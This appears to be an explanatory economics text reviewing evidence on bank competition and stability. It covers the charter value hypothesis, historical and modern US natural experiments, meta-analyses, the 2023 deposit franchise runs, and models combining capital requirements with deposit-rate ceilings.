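The capital needed to open a national bank depended on the town's population in the latest census. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 people in the 1870 census and 7,094 in the 1880 census, so once the 1880 figures came out, a new national bank there needed twice as much capital as before. Existing banks did not have to raise more capital when their town grew.

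Carlson and colleagues collected the yearly balance sheets of all national banks from 1867 to 1904. For each of the 1870, 1880 and 1890 censuses, they studied towns that already had a national bank and had fewer than 6,000 people at the previous census, and followed the existing banks for the next ten years. More than 95 percent of these towns had only one or two national banks.

A town of 9,000 differs from a town of 3,000 in many ways, so the comparison has to concentrate on towns close to the threshold. The method is called a regression discontinuity. For an outcome y, such as the number of banks that open over the next decade, Carlson and colleagues estimate

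y = a + b·D + c·(P − 6,000) + d·D·(P − 6,000),

where P is the town's population and D is 1 if P is above 6,000 and 0 otherwise. The equation draws one straight line through the towns below the threshold and another through those above it. The slopes, c and c + d, capture the gradual effect of town size. At 6,000 people the lines are b apart, and this gap is the estimated effect of the higher capital requirement.

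The method fails if something else also changes at 6,000 people. But in the decade before a census, towns just above and just below the threshold had gained about the same number of banks, and their banks' loans had grown at similar rates. In a 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues also tested false thresholds between 4,000 and 8,000. The drop in entry was largest at the true threshold and not statistically significant away from it. Existing bankers had a motive to inflate the census count, but towns did not cluster just above the threshold. Bankers also did not seem to rush to open banks before a census could raise the requirement.

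Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) later reproduced the results in a report for the Institute for Replication, *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*. The table gives the main published estimates.

| Outcome over, or at the end of, the next ten years | Sample average | Difference just above 6,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.28 fewer |
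| Growth of existing banks' loans | 27% | 12 to 16 points lower |
| Existing banks that failed | 4% | 7 to 9 points lower |
| Existing banks with substantial seized property | 7% | 8 points lower |
| Existing banks' capital as a share of assets | 29% | About 3 points higher |
| Farm output per person in the county | $63 | $9 to $12 lower |

The higher requirement kept out many new banks. In the draft's charts, about 0.35 national banks per town opened over a decade in towns just below the threshold, compared with 0.1 in towns just above it. State-chartered banks did not make up the difference.

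The estimated difference in failure rates is larger than the average failure rate because failures were unusually common just below the threshold and very rare just above it. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the calculation used roughly 900 to 1,100 bank records, and at the average rate only 35 to 45 of those banks would have failed.

### The threat of a rival

Existing banks responded to the entry rules even where no new bank opened. In towns that gained no bank during the decade, loans grew 14 to 18 percentage points less above the threshold than below it, and lending slowed as soon as the census results came out. Carlson and colleagues suggest that banks had been lending generously to deter new banks, since a town with well-served borrowers is less attractive to them. Once the law made entry harder, existing banks had less need to do this.

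The timing also fits the charter value hypothesis, because a charter gains value as soon as the bank's owners expect less competition. The study does not measure charter values directly. Its closest evidence is that banks above the threshold were less likely to close voluntarily in hard times, perhaps because their owners expected higher profits later.

Banks below the threshold could have failed more often because they earned less, without choosing more risk. But they also held less capital relative to their assets and were more likely to own property taken from borrowers who defaulted. This suggests they borrowed more and made worse loans, although the evidence for both is statistically weaker than the evidence on failures.

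The result fits poorly with Boyd and de Nicoló's theory, which predicts that competition makes borrowers safer, especially when a one-bank town gains a rival. Almost all the towns in this study had one or two national banks, yet banks failed more often where entry was easier. If borrowers did become safer, something else outweighed the benefit.

### What the barrier cost the towns

The average bank in a town near the threshold had a little over $220,000 of loans. A reduction of 12 to 16 percentage points in loan growth therefore left it with about $30,000 less in loans at the end of the decade. Some of the loans it didn't make would have gone bad, but others would have paid for land, livestock or machinery.

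Counties with towns just above the threshold had 14 to 18 percent less farm output per person ten years later, and 12 to 14 percent fewer farms per person. After the censuses of 1880 and 1890, they also had less capital invested in manufacturing, but their manufacturing output and number of factories were not clearly lower. These differences were measured at the end of the decade, so they already include any harm that bank failures had done to local business.

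The estimates for farming look too large to be accurate. The rule deterred only about one new bank for every four towns, and the output figures cover whole counties, which often contained more than one town with a national bank. Counties with towns just above the threshold also had fewer farms to begin with. The lending estimates are better evidence of the harm the barrier did because they come from the banks' own accounts.

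### How well did the results survive rechecking?

Calef and colleagues reproduced the published tables apart from one small discrepancy in a manufacturing estimate, which they traced to an error in the code. They then changed the choice of towns, the treatment of extreme values and the control variables.

Adding controls for growth in manufacturing and farm values weakened the result for entry. The estimated reduction fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 banks per town, and most of the estimates were no longer statistically significant. But the statistical procedure also selected a narrower range of towns, which in one case cut the number below the threshold from 441 to 142. The smaller sample may explain the loss of significance as much as the controls do.

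When Calef and colleagues limited the charts to towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and fitted curves instead of straight lines, the jump in entry at the threshold changed direction. This is a reason not to rely on any one chart, but it is weak evidence that the effect was absent, because a curve fitted to about 300 towns can bend sharply at its ends, where the method measures the jump.

The lending result was sensitive to how extreme values were handled. Carlson and colleagues had replaced the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end with less extreme ones. When Calef and colleagues dropped those banks instead, the estimated effect on loan growth fell to between 7 and 11 points and mostly lost significance. With the unadjusted values, the effect was larger than the published estimate. The farm results held when they controlled for past levels of output, which partly addresses the concern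 that the counties differed from the start. However, dropping extreme values weakened the result for farm output.

They concluded that the study was mostly robust. However, they did not run the same range of checks on the failure estimate, which matters most for the charter value hypothesis. They reproduced the estimate exactly and found no problem with extreme values in a related measure of losses.

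### Competition without a safety net

National banks in this period had no deposit insurance, no central bank to lend to them in a panic, and little reason to expect a government rescue. If a bank failed, its shareholders could have to pay up to the book value of their shares, on top of losing their investment. The banks' capital averaged 29 percent of assets, compared with 6 percent at the large bank holding companies that Demsetz and colleagues studied between 1986 and 1994.

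Depositors and owners therefore both had good reason to be careful, but easier entry led to more bank failures. This supports Hellmann and colleagues' claim that competition can encourage risk-taking even without deposit insurance.

The nineteenth-century evidence does not show how strong the effect was in the 1980s. By then, deposit insurance gave owners more reason to gamble, but banks also faced closer supervision. The nineteenth-century banks had one office each, so a poor local harvest could hurt most of their borrowers at once, and the data include the severe panics of 1873 and 1893. Having slightly less capital probably put a bank in more danger than it would have in a calmer period with a central bank.

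### Why did loan losses fall after states allowed branches?

Removing branching limits in the late twentieth century seems to have had the opposite effect. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* that banks' loan losses and operating costs fell sharply after states let them open branches statewide. In *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, they used data from 1978 to 1992 to estimate how the typical state would have differed under other rules.

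| Rules in force | Loans written off each year | Operating costs as a share of assets | Average interest on loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statewide branching or interstate banking | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Statewide branching only | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Both | 0.4% | 3.3% | 10.8% |

If a state opened its market during a recession, loan losses would have fallen afterwards anyway, so Jayaratne and Strahan controlled for the business cycle. The improvements after branching reform remained, although the fall in loan losses was much smaller under some methods. The further improvement after interstate banking disappeared once they controlled for income growth in each state. Most states had opened to outside banks at about the same time, which made the effect hard to separate from other changes.

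Borrowers received most of the savings through lower interest rates, while deposit rates did not change. State economies also grew significantly faster after branching reform. Jayaratne and Strahan attributed this partly to the growth of the banks that were best at choosing borrowers, but they were unsure whether the faster growth would last beyond ten years.

They found little sign that banks had moved into safer lending. Credit card and commercial loans, two of the riskier categories, did not shrink. They concluded that better-run banks had taken business from worse-run ones, which branching restrictions had protected. An earlier version of the 1998 paper reported only limited support for the alternative explanation that competition had disciplined bank managers.

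This reform is a less direct test of the charter value hypothesis than the nineteenth-century capital rule because it exposed banks to new rivals but also let them expand, merge and spread their loans over a wider area. Bank profits rose slightly in some of Jayaratne and Strahan's estimates, so the average bank may have had no less to lose than before. That average could hide large differences between banks that gained customers and banks that lost them. Keeley, by contrast, found that large banks' charter values fell after branching reform.

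### Banks closer to their new rivals

Jiang and colleagues looked for differences among banks in the same state. States often opened their borders to banks from only a few other states at a time. When California opened to banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California probably faced more new competition than those in the north, because a bank is more likely to expand nearby.

For each bank, Jiang and colleagues added up 1/ln(distance) over all the states whose banks could enter, measuring the distance in miles to each state's capital. They then averaged this across each holding company's banks, weighted by assets, and took the logarithm. The data covered 446 publicly traded companies from 1987 to 1995.

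Companies more exposed to competition were riskier. A company that moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure would see the volatility of its share price rise by an estimated 48 percent and its profits fall by about half a percentage point of assets. More of its income would come from activities other than lending, and it would be 12 percent more likely to lend to a new customer, whose finances it knew less well. The link with risk also held among small companies and those that had made no acquisitions. Earlier levels of bank risk did not predict when a state opened its borders.

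A loss of charter value can itself make a bank's shares more volatile, so the volatility of its assets is a better guide to risk. Jiang and colleagues estimated asset volatility with an option-pricing model and found that it rose even more than share volatility.

The sizes of the estimated effects are still doubtful. Suppose only Arizona's banks could enter California. A California bank 370 miles from Phoenix would have an exposure of 1/ln(370), or 0.169, and one 750 miles away would have an exposure of 0.151. The logarithms of these exposures differ by 0.11, but the 48 percent figure is for a difference of 0.82. Companies with banks in several states would differ more, but the figure still seems to be extrapolated from small differences within states to a much larger change.

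Jiang and colleagues also report that the same change in exposure would lower charter value, measured by the ratio of the market to the book value of assets, by 44 percent. A fall that large is close to impossible on the usual definition of the ratio, which counts debts at book value. A bank with $94 of debts for every $100 of assets therefore cannot have a ratio below 0.94. The finding that charter values fell is more believable than the estimate of how much they fell.

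### How both findings can be true

Jayaratne and Strahan measured losses on all the loans in a state, while Jiang and colleagues measured risk at individual banking companies. Average losses can fall even if every bank becomes riskier, as long as banks with lower losses gain enough of the lending.

Suppose a state has two banks, each with $500 million of loans. The good bank loses 0.4 percent a year and the bad one 2 percent, so the state's average loss is 1.2 percent. After the reform, competition leads both to take more risk, and their loss rates rise by a quarter, to 0.5 and 2.5 percent. But the good bank now has $875 million of the loans and the bad one only $125 million, so the state's average loss falls to 0.75 percent.

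The later study compared banks within a state, and such a comparison can't detect any effect that a reform had on all of them equally. If opening the border made every bank in California safer, but helped those near Arizona least, the banks near Arizona would still look riskier by comparison. When Jiang and colleagues used the date on which a state first opened to outside banks, or the concentration of its banking industry, they found no significant link with risk. They think other changes within states obscured the effect, but the average effect may simply have been small.

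Banks may also respond to competition by adding capital. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that the removal of geographic limits between 1986 and 2014 led US banks to aim for higher capital ratios. The change was especially large around the Riegle-Neal Act. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Keeley's argument and of what happened in the nineteenth-century towns.

### Competition that removed weak banks

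In the 1920s and 1930s, states that allowed branches had fewer bank failures, even though banks with branches were more likely to fail than banks without them. Using data on national banks, Carlson and Mitchener (2005) argue in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* that branch banks increased competition and forced weak banks out of the industry, which left the remaining system stronger even if the branch banks themselves were not especially safe.

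Competition from branch banks can make a state's banking system safer even if the branch banks themselves fail more often than the average bank. Suppose a state without branching enters the Depression with 70 sound banks, of which 10 percent fail, and 30 weak ones, of which 40 percent fail. It loses 19 of its 100 banks, or 19 percent. Another state had the same banks, but competition from 10 branch banks has already driven out 25 of the weak ones. If 20 percent of the branch banks fail, and the other banks fail at the same rates as in the first state, it loses 11 of its 85 banks, or 13 percent.

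According to a summary by Carlson and colleagues, Carlson and Mitchener (2009) found that banks facing a large, diversified entrant either left the market or became more efficient, which made them more likely to survive a severe shock. Entry in the nineteenth-century towns also increased competition, but it could not bring in a bank with loans spread across many towns, because the law confined each national bank to one office.

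Some of the extra failures in those towns may also have been weak banks losing out to stronger ones. Carlson and colleagues followed the banks that existed at each census, so their estimate does not measure how healthy a town's banks were after the weak ones had gone. But they counted a bank as failed only if the authorities judged it insolvent and appointed a receiver, which is a more costly way to remove a weak bank than selling it or closing it while it can still repay its depositors.

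Competition can improve the system in this way only if weak banks leave, and many insolvent Texas thrifts stayed open in the 1980s.

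## What do the pooled studies and today's banks show?

These natural experiments all come from the United States. Economists have also compared competition and bank safety in many other countries, with conflicting results. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and concluded that, on average, competition had almost no relationship with stability.

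### An average close to zero

The 31 studies measured competition by banks' profit margins, by the market share of the largest banks or by how closely banks' revenues followed their costs. Their measures of stability included bad loans, volatile profits, bank failures and national banking crises. Zigraiova and Havranek couldn't average estimates in such different units, so they converted each one into a partial correlation. This is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two things move together after allowing for the study's other variables. The formula uses t, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df, which is roughly the number of observations:

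partial correlation = t/√(t² + df).

Economists usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. An estimate exactly twice its standard error has a partial correlation of 0.10 in a study with 400 observations, but only 0.02 in a study with 10,000. A large study can therefore find a statistically significant link that is very weak.

In Zigraiova and Havranek's analysis, a positive number means that more competition goes with more stability. The average partial correlation was −0.001, or −0.012 if every study counts equally. Even 0.07 is considered small by a common benchmark based on about 22,000 partial correlations from across economics.

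Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”*, checked this result by re-examining the 31 studies and adding 762 estimates from 35 others. The average for the combined set was also −0.001, or −0.009 when each study had equal weight. The effect was negligible in the 35 new studies alone, too.

Published results may be skewed if researchers tend not to report certain findings. Small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, so if their results fall mostly on one side, results on the other side may be missing. Zigraiova and Havranek saw signs that results favourable to competition were missing, and correcting for this raised their average to between 0.005 and 0.065. Bandaranayake and colleagues found only mixed evidence of this bias. Their corrected averages ranged from −0.018 to 0.054, and none was statistically significant.

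The average held up much better than the explanations for why studies disagree. Zigraiova and Havranek reported 13 findings about how a study's data and methods affected its result. When Bandaranayake and colleagues recoded the same 31 studies, they matched about 95 percent of the original entries but confirmed only six of the 13 findings. With the new studies included, they clearly confirmed two. One was that studies tend to be more favourable to competition if they measure it by how closely revenues follow costs. The meta-analysis is therefore a poor guide to where competition is dangerous.

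Competition could still have an effect in some places even if the average is near zero. If the partial correlation were 0.2 in half of the world's banking systems and −0.2 in the other half, the average would be zero, and any government that relied on it would be wrong about its own banks. A U-shaped relationship could also produce an average near zero.

Combining different measures of stability causes a similar problem. If competition makes loans safer but bank failures more common, as it can in Arping's model, a study of bad loans and a study of failures will reach opposite conclusions about the same market.

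### Does the effect differ between countries?

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2011), in *Bank competition and stability*, estimated the relationship between banks' market power and their stability separately for each of 79 countries, using data on individual banks from 1994 to 2009. They measured market power by the Lerner index, the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price. A bank that earns $6 a year on each $100 of assets, at a marginal cost of $5.25, has an index of 12.5 percent. The average across countries was 12.4 percent.

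They measured stability by the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets)/volatility of the return on assets.

Suppose a bank earns an average of 1 percent on its assets, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and has capital equal to 9 percent of its assets. Its Z-score is 20, which means its return would have to fall 20 standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

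In the average country, banks with less market power were closer to insolvency, as the charter value hypothesis predicts. A fall of one standard deviation in the Lerner index, or about 13 percentage points, went with a Z-score about 20 percent lower. But the estimates varied widely by country. In the country with the strongest link, the same fall would roughly halve the Z-score, while in some others it would raise it. Part of this variation is probably chance, because a country needed only 50 yearly observations of banks to be included.

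The generosity of deposit insurance explained some of the differences. The link between market power and stability was more than twice as strong in countries with very generous insurance as in those with very limited insurance. This makes sense if insurance encourages banks to take more risk and a valuable charter discourages them.

The link was also over 50 percent stronger where lenders shared the most information about borrowers than where they shared the least. Beck and colleagues had expected this because borrowers who need to protect their credit record have less reason to take risks when a bank charges them more, which should weaken the effect that Boyd and de Nicoló described. The link was also stronger where capital rules were stricter, although Beck and colleagues had expected it to be weaker there.

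They then estimated the effect in a country that responded to a crisis with more generous deposit insurance and tighter limits on banks' activities, which they expected to make banks more alike. There, the same loss of market power would go with a 38 percent fall in the Z-score, instead of 20 percent. The danger from competition may therefore depend on a country's other banking rules.

Higher profits raise both the Lerner index and the Z-score, which is a weakness of this approach. If the bank in the example earned 2 percent instead of 1 percent, its Z-score would be 22 even if its loans had not changed. Beck and colleagues therefore looked at each part of the Z-score separately and found that banks with more market power also had more capital and steadier profits.

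But they found no significant link between market power and bad loans. They suggest that bad loans may have distorted the result by reducing earnings and therefore the Lerner index. That would make banks with low margins seem to have more bad loans, however, so it can't explain why no link appeared. Their results are good evidence that banks with higher margins are better able to survive losses, but not that they lend more carefully.

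### Which US banks failed after 2007?

In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Akins, Li and colleagues (2016) used the financial crisis to study actual bank failures. They followed 7,351 US commercial banks, of which 264 failed between 2008 and 2010. They measured competition by how evenly banks and thrifts shared the deposits in each state in 2006. For a bank that operated in several states, they averaged the state measures, weighted by the bank's deposits in each.

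Just before the crisis, banks in more concentrated states earned wider interest margins and held more capital, which fits the charter value hypothesis. But they also held riskier assets, as Boyd and de Nicoló's theory predicts, and the extra capital did not offset the added risk. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with about a quarter higher odds of failure, and regulators took formal action more often against banks in more concentrated states.

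Akins and colleagues also conclude that a lack of competition among lenders helped to inflate house prices. Prices in states with more concentrated banking rose more between 2001 and 2006 and fell more between 2007 and 2010. In data on almost 23 million mortgage applications from 2006, lenders facing more competition rejected a larger share, especially when the borrower's income was low compared with the loan.

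The housing boom could also explain the failures, even if competition had no effect. The study covers thousands of banks, but most operated in a single state, so it largely compares 51 markets (the states and Washington, DC). Nevada and Arizona had concentrated banking, and house prices there more than doubled before falling by 47 and 38 percent. A few such states could produce much of the result. Georgia lost 48 of its 310 banks, more than any other state, and its deposits were slightly less concentrated than average.

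Deposit concentration is also an imperfect guide to competition for mortgages. In *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, Li and Song (2023) found a correlation of only 0.39 between banks' exposure to concentrated deposit markets and their exposure to concentrated mortgage markets.

Akins and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with studies of deregulation. When a state removes barriers to entry, untested banks enter and older ones lose business, so failures may rise for a while even if a competitive market is safer once it has settled. This could apply to the reforms of the 1980s. It is less convincing for the nineteenth-century towns, because Carlson and colleagues measured failures over ten years and followed only banks that already existed.

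### Expensive shares and cheap deposits

In a recent study, De Nicolò found that US bank holding companies with higher charter values later had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency between 1995 and 2023. Demsetz and colleagues had found the reverse for 1986 to 1994. De Nicolò concludes that the data reject the charter value hypothesis. *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò and Zotova, 2022) had already reported a similar pattern among publicly traded banks in the United States, Europe and Asia, where a higher q predicted more risk once q was above 1.

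Li and Song, by contrast, found that banks with more power over their depositors took less risk. They studied 3,437 banks from 1996 to 2020 and measured this power by the deposit beta, the share of a change in market interest rates that a bank passes on to the rate it pays for funds. If the Federal Reserve raises its rate by one percentage point and a bank then pays 0.3 points more, the bank's beta is 0.3. A bank with a low beta can keep paying little without losing many customers. The average beta in the sample was 0.34.

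In 2009, the third of banks with the most deposit market power had loan losses of 0.83 percent of their assets, compared with 1.33 percent for the third with the least. The difference was smaller in other years and after Li and Song controlled for size, location and sources of income. Over the whole period, banks with a beta 0.1 lower had annual losses about 0.03 percentage points lower, where the average loss was 0.33 percent. They also kept about 3.5 percentage points less of their assets in the loans that regulators class as riskiest.

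Li and Song tested whether low-beta banks have safer loans only because they operate in quiet places with few risky borrowers. They examined 2,232 other banks that each took deposits in only one county, and compared banks in the same county and quarter. The link between low beta and safer loans remained almost as strong. This comparison has an advantage over one between states because banks in the same county went through the same housing boom.

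The link between power over depositors and lower risk was about 35 to 40 percent weaker from 2009 to 2015, when interest rates were near zero. At such low rates, a bank can't pay depositors much less than the market rate, so its power over them brings in little profit. The weaker link is evidence against another explanation, that cautious managers neither compete hard for deposits nor make risky loans, because the effect of their temperament should have stayed the same. Regulators were also pressing weak banks to rebuild their capital in those years, which could also have weakened the link, but Li and Song found that it strengthened with interest rates even when they left those years out.

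The deposit beta used in one study captures only one source of charter value, while the Tobin's q used in the other also includes the value of government guarantees. A large bank that pays market rates on deposits but can expect a rescue may therefore have a higher q and riskier loans than a bank with cheap deposits. De Nicolò found that rents from government guarantees and from pricing power were both associated with a higher q.

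The samples also differ, because most of Li and Song's banks were small, and studies of q mostly leave out small banks. When Li and Song looked only at the 500 largest banks, which held 94 percent of all assets, those with low betas still had safer assets but no longer had more capital for their size. This is closer to De Nicolò's result on capital, but it doesn't explain why his high-q companies had less capital.

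*Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* (2014) offers a possible reason. In its model, banks take risks by borrowing to buy risky securities, and a bank with a more valuable charter can borrow more. Such a bank is less willing to take a risk of any given size, but the extra borrowing allows it to take larger risks.

Suppose two banks each have $6 million of capital, one with a charter worth $4 million and the other with a charter worth $14 million. Lenders will finance securities worth ten times the charter, so the first bank can buy $40 million and the second $140 million. The securities earn the owners an average of 1 percent but have a 5 percent chance of ruining the bank.

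| | Charter worth $4 million | Charter worth $14 million |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' total stake | $10 million | $20 million |
| Securities the bank can buy | $40 million | $140 million |
| Average gain | $0.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Expected loss of the stake | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Choice | Stay out | Buy |

If the second bank could also buy only $40 million, it would stay out, because its $0.4 million gain would be smaller than its expected loss of $1 million. The charter still discourages risk, but the extra borrowing more than cancels the effect. De Nicolò reaches a similar conclusion from other models. These models support the idea that owners with more to lose have a reason to be careful, but they do not always predict that banks with valuable charters will be safer.

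The two sets of results are therefore partly compatible. To reconcile them fully, researchers would need to show that the part of q that comes from cheap deposits is associated with less risk and the rest with more.

### What happens when interest rates rise?

If cheap deposits make banks careful, a rise in interest rates should make low-beta banks even more careful, because their margins grow. Duque Gabriel and colleagues tested this prediction of their model with confidential Federal Reserve data on individual loans from 2015 to 2024. The data include each bank's own estimate of the probability that a borrower will default, so the researchers could measure risk without waiting for loans to go bad.

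The Federal Reserve often raises rates when the economy is strong and borrowers look safe anyway. Duque Gabriel and colleagues therefore used only rate changes that surprised financial markets. They also compared loans from different banks to the same firm in the same quarter, so that a change in the firm's prospects could not explain the result. They measured the betas with data from 1984 to 2014 to keep events during the study from affecting them.

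After an unexpected rise in rates, banks in general took less credit risk for nearly two years, and those with low betas cut it the most. Differences in capital did not explain the larger cut. The result is evidence of the incentive at the centre of the charter value hypothesis, since the banks that gained the most future profit also became the most cautious. Duque Gabriel and colleagues warn that policies to increase competition for deposits could weaken this effect.

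But these profits don't depend on limits on entry like those of the 1950s, since both studies examine lending after the Riegle-Neal Act opened the country to interstate banking. Duque Gabriel and colleagues cite other economists who have traced low deposit rates partly to customers who take little notice of the interest they earn. A bank can have a valuable charter even in an open market if its depositors rarely move their money.

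### When depositors leave

Depositors do sometimes move their money. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its depositors rushed to withdraw, and Signature Bank and First Republic failed soon after. In *Deposit Franchise Runs*, Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of cheap deposits helped cause these runs.

In the year before, the Federal Reserve had raised short-term interest rates by nearly five percentage points, and long-term rates had risen by about 2.5 points. Existing loans and bonds lost value, as thrifts' mortgages had around 1980. Drechsler and colleagues estimate the fall at about $1.7 trillion for US banks, which had $2.2 trillion of capital. Most of these losses were unrealised, meaning the banks had not sold the assets and their accounts did not show the full fall. Yet until March 2023, bank shares did about as well as the rest of the stock market.

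Investors were apparently counting on cheap deposits to make up for the losses. The part of charter value that comes from paying depositors less than market rates is the deposit franchise. Drechsler and colleagues value it as

deposit franchise = D × [(1 − β)r − c]/(r + δ),

where D is the amount of deposits, β the deposit beta, r the long-term interest rate, c the yearly cost of serving each dollar of deposits, and δ the share of deposits that leaves in an ordinary year. The top of the fraction is the yearly profit on a dollar of deposits, and the bottom converts this shrinking stream of profits into a present value.

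US banks had $17.5 trillion of deposits at the end of 2022. Assuming that banks pay depositors 40 percent of the market interest rate (a beta of 0.4), spend 1.2 percent of deposits a year on running the deposit business, and lose 10 percent of deposits each year, the deposit franchise was worth −$0.45 trillion in 2021, when the long-term rate was 1.5 percent. At 4 percent, it was worth $1.5 trillion. The gain of almost $2 trillion was slightly larger than the loss on banks' assets.

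These figures depend heavily on how long deposits stay. Drechsler and colleagues assume an average of ten years, but the Comptroller's office reports five to six for large banks. At five years, the same formula gives a franchise value of only about $0.9 trillion in 2022.

They also made separate estimates for about 700 banks with at least $1 billion of assets. The table shows what the average bank was worth to its owners, as a percentage of its assets in December 2021.

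| What the estimate includes | December 2021 | February 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at market value, minus deposits | 10.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| The same, plus the franchise on insured deposits | 8.8% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| The same, plus the franchise on all deposits | 8.9% | 13.1% | 9.9% |

Between December 2021 and February 2023, the average bank's assets lost about 8 percent of their value, while its deposit franchise grew from roughly nothing to 11 percent of assets. Almost no banks were insolvent in February 2023 when the franchise is counted, but about a quarter would have been without it. A year later, the franchise had shrunk to about 7 percent of assets, mainly because banks were passing on more of the rise in rates to depositors.

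The bank keeps this value only if its depositors stay. Suppose the example bank, with $100 million of assets and $94 million of deposits, loses 8 percent on its assets and gains a deposit franchise worth $11 million. Its assets are then worth $2 million less than its deposits, but the franchise makes the owners' stake worth $9 million.

If half of the franchise comes from deposits above the insurance limit and those depositors all leave, the bank loses $5.5 million of future profits. It survives, with $3.5 million left for the owners. But if nine-tenths of the franchise comes from uninsured deposits and those depositors leave, only $1.1 million of it remains, too little to cover the $2 million shortfall. The bank is then insolvent, even though it sold its assets at full market value and none of its borrowers defaulted. Uninsured depositors who expect the others to leave therefore have good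 reason to leave first.

Silicon Valley Bank was close to the second case. Almost all of its deposits were uninsured business accounts that paid very little interest. Drechsler and colleagues estimate that losing its uninsured deposits would have made it insolvent, and that the same kind of loss would have left Signature and First Republic worth only about 2 percent of their assets. Every other large bank in the sample would have kept at least 5 percent. Citigroup also had many uninsured deposits, but it paid close to the market rate on them, so it had little franchise to lose. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the shares of banks with many uninsured deposits fell further than others, but only if those deposits had a low beta.

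Drechsler and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1 percent of banks were at risk of such a run. Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos and colleagues (2024) had put the share at about a third if the government did not step in. They tested whether banks' assets would cover withdrawals but did not estimate the value of the deposit franchise. The lower figure fits the small number of failures better, although the government's response to the first failures may have prevented others.

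These runs do not contradict Li and Song's results, which cover bad loans through 2020. A bank with a low beta can choose safe borrowers and still be vulnerable to a run. But the runs do show a limit of charter value, since the deposit franchise may disappear when the bank needs it, whereas capital can absorb a loss whether or not depositors stay.

A bank can increase its risk by trying to protect its franchise. When interest rates fall, it earns less on its deposits but still has to pay for branches and staff. Long-term loans and bonds help offset this because they gain value as rates fall. If rates rise, the same assets lose value and the bank depends more on its depositors staying. Short-term assets would make it safer from a run but could leave it insolvent after a large fall in rates.

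A bank with enough capital can survive both. Drechsler and colleagues consider a bank with half its deposits uninsured and a beta of 0.5 on those deposits. It would need capital of about 9 percent of its assets if interest rates never went above 10 percent, and 20 percent to be safe at any interest rate.

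## Can capital rules replace protected profits?

Capital gives a bank's owners something to lose, just as a valuable charter does, and a regulator can require more capital without restricting competition. If owners have to put enough of their own money at risk, protected profits may be unnecessary.

Hellmann and colleagues argued that capital requirements alone are a wasteful way to prevent gambling. Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so a higher requirement lowers its future profits and therefore its charter value.

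### Two effects of an extra dollar

In the earlier example, a bank that earned 6 percent on the prudent asset and paid depositors 5.7 percent had a charter worth $3 per $100 of deposits, and it gambled. Suppose its regulator now requires capital, which the bank invests along with the deposits. Investors want a 10 percent return on capital, but the prudent asset earns only 6 percent, so each dollar of capital costs the bank 4 cents a year.

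A dollar of the owners' money grows to $1.06 in the prudent asset. In the gamble it grows to $1.11 half the time and is worth nothing to them otherwise, an average of about 56 cents. Each dollar of capital therefore reduces the gain from gambling by about 50 cents. But the yearly cost of 4 cents also takes 40 cents off the charter's value, which reduces the expected loss from gambling by 18 cents. With K dollars of capital per $100 of deposits, the no-gambling condition becomes

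2.35 − 0.505K ≤ 1.35 − 0.18K.

| Capital | Charter value | Gain from gambling | Expected loss of charter value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.35 | $1.35 | Gamble |
| $2 | $2.20 | $1.34 | $0.99 | Gamble |
| $4 | $1.40 | $0.33 | $0.63 | Prudent |

The bank becomes prudent at about $3.10 of capital, even though its charter has by then lost two-fifths of its value.

A higher capital requirement can lead banks to take more risk if their owners are very patient. With a discount factor above about 0.96, the loss of charter value encourages risk more than the owners' larger stake discourages it, and Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the best capital requirement is zero. In the example, however, such owners would discount future profits at less than 4 percent a year while paying 10 percent for new capital. Repullo (2002), in *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking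 in Banking*, uses the same rate for future profits and capital, reasoning that owners this patient would leave their profits in the bank until it no longer needed outside capital.

### Why add a ceiling on deposit rates?

The table keeps the deposit rate at 5.7 percent, but banks can bid against each other for deposits. With $2 of capital, prudent banks in the example would pay about 5.62 percent and would barely prefer prudence to gambling with the deposits they already have. But a bank could still gain by outbidding its rivals, growing quickly and gambling with all its deposits.

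A regulator relying on capital alone has to require enough to make even this strategy unprofitable. A ceiling on deposit rates prevents the bidding directly. If the elasticity of deposits stays at 19, each of these rules keeps the example banks prudent:

| Rule | Capital per $100 of deposits | Rate paid to depositors |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirement alone | $4.10 | 5.54% |
| Capital requirement and a 5.63% ceiling | $2.00 | 5.62% |
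| Capital requirement and a 5.54% ceiling | $0.70 | 5.54% |
| 5.50% ceiling alone | None | 5.50% |

With a deposit-rate ceiling of 5.54 percent, depositors earn as much as under the capital requirement alone, but the bank needs only about a sixth of the capital. Hellmann and colleagues prove that some combination of a ceiling and a capital requirement is always better for banks, and no worse for depositors, than a capital requirement alone. They do not make this claim for an extended version of the model, where a lower capital requirement can hurt borrowers by leaving banks with less to lend.

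The 5.63 percent ceiling is slightly above what prudent banks choose to pay depositors, so it restrains only a bank that wants to gamble. Hellmann and colleagues favour such a ceiling for rich countries because it gives prudent banks no reason to compete for deposits with gifts, such as toasters, instead of interest. They would set it at a fixed margin above the yield on Treasury securities, because Regulation Q's fixed caps fell below inflation after the oil shock of 1973.

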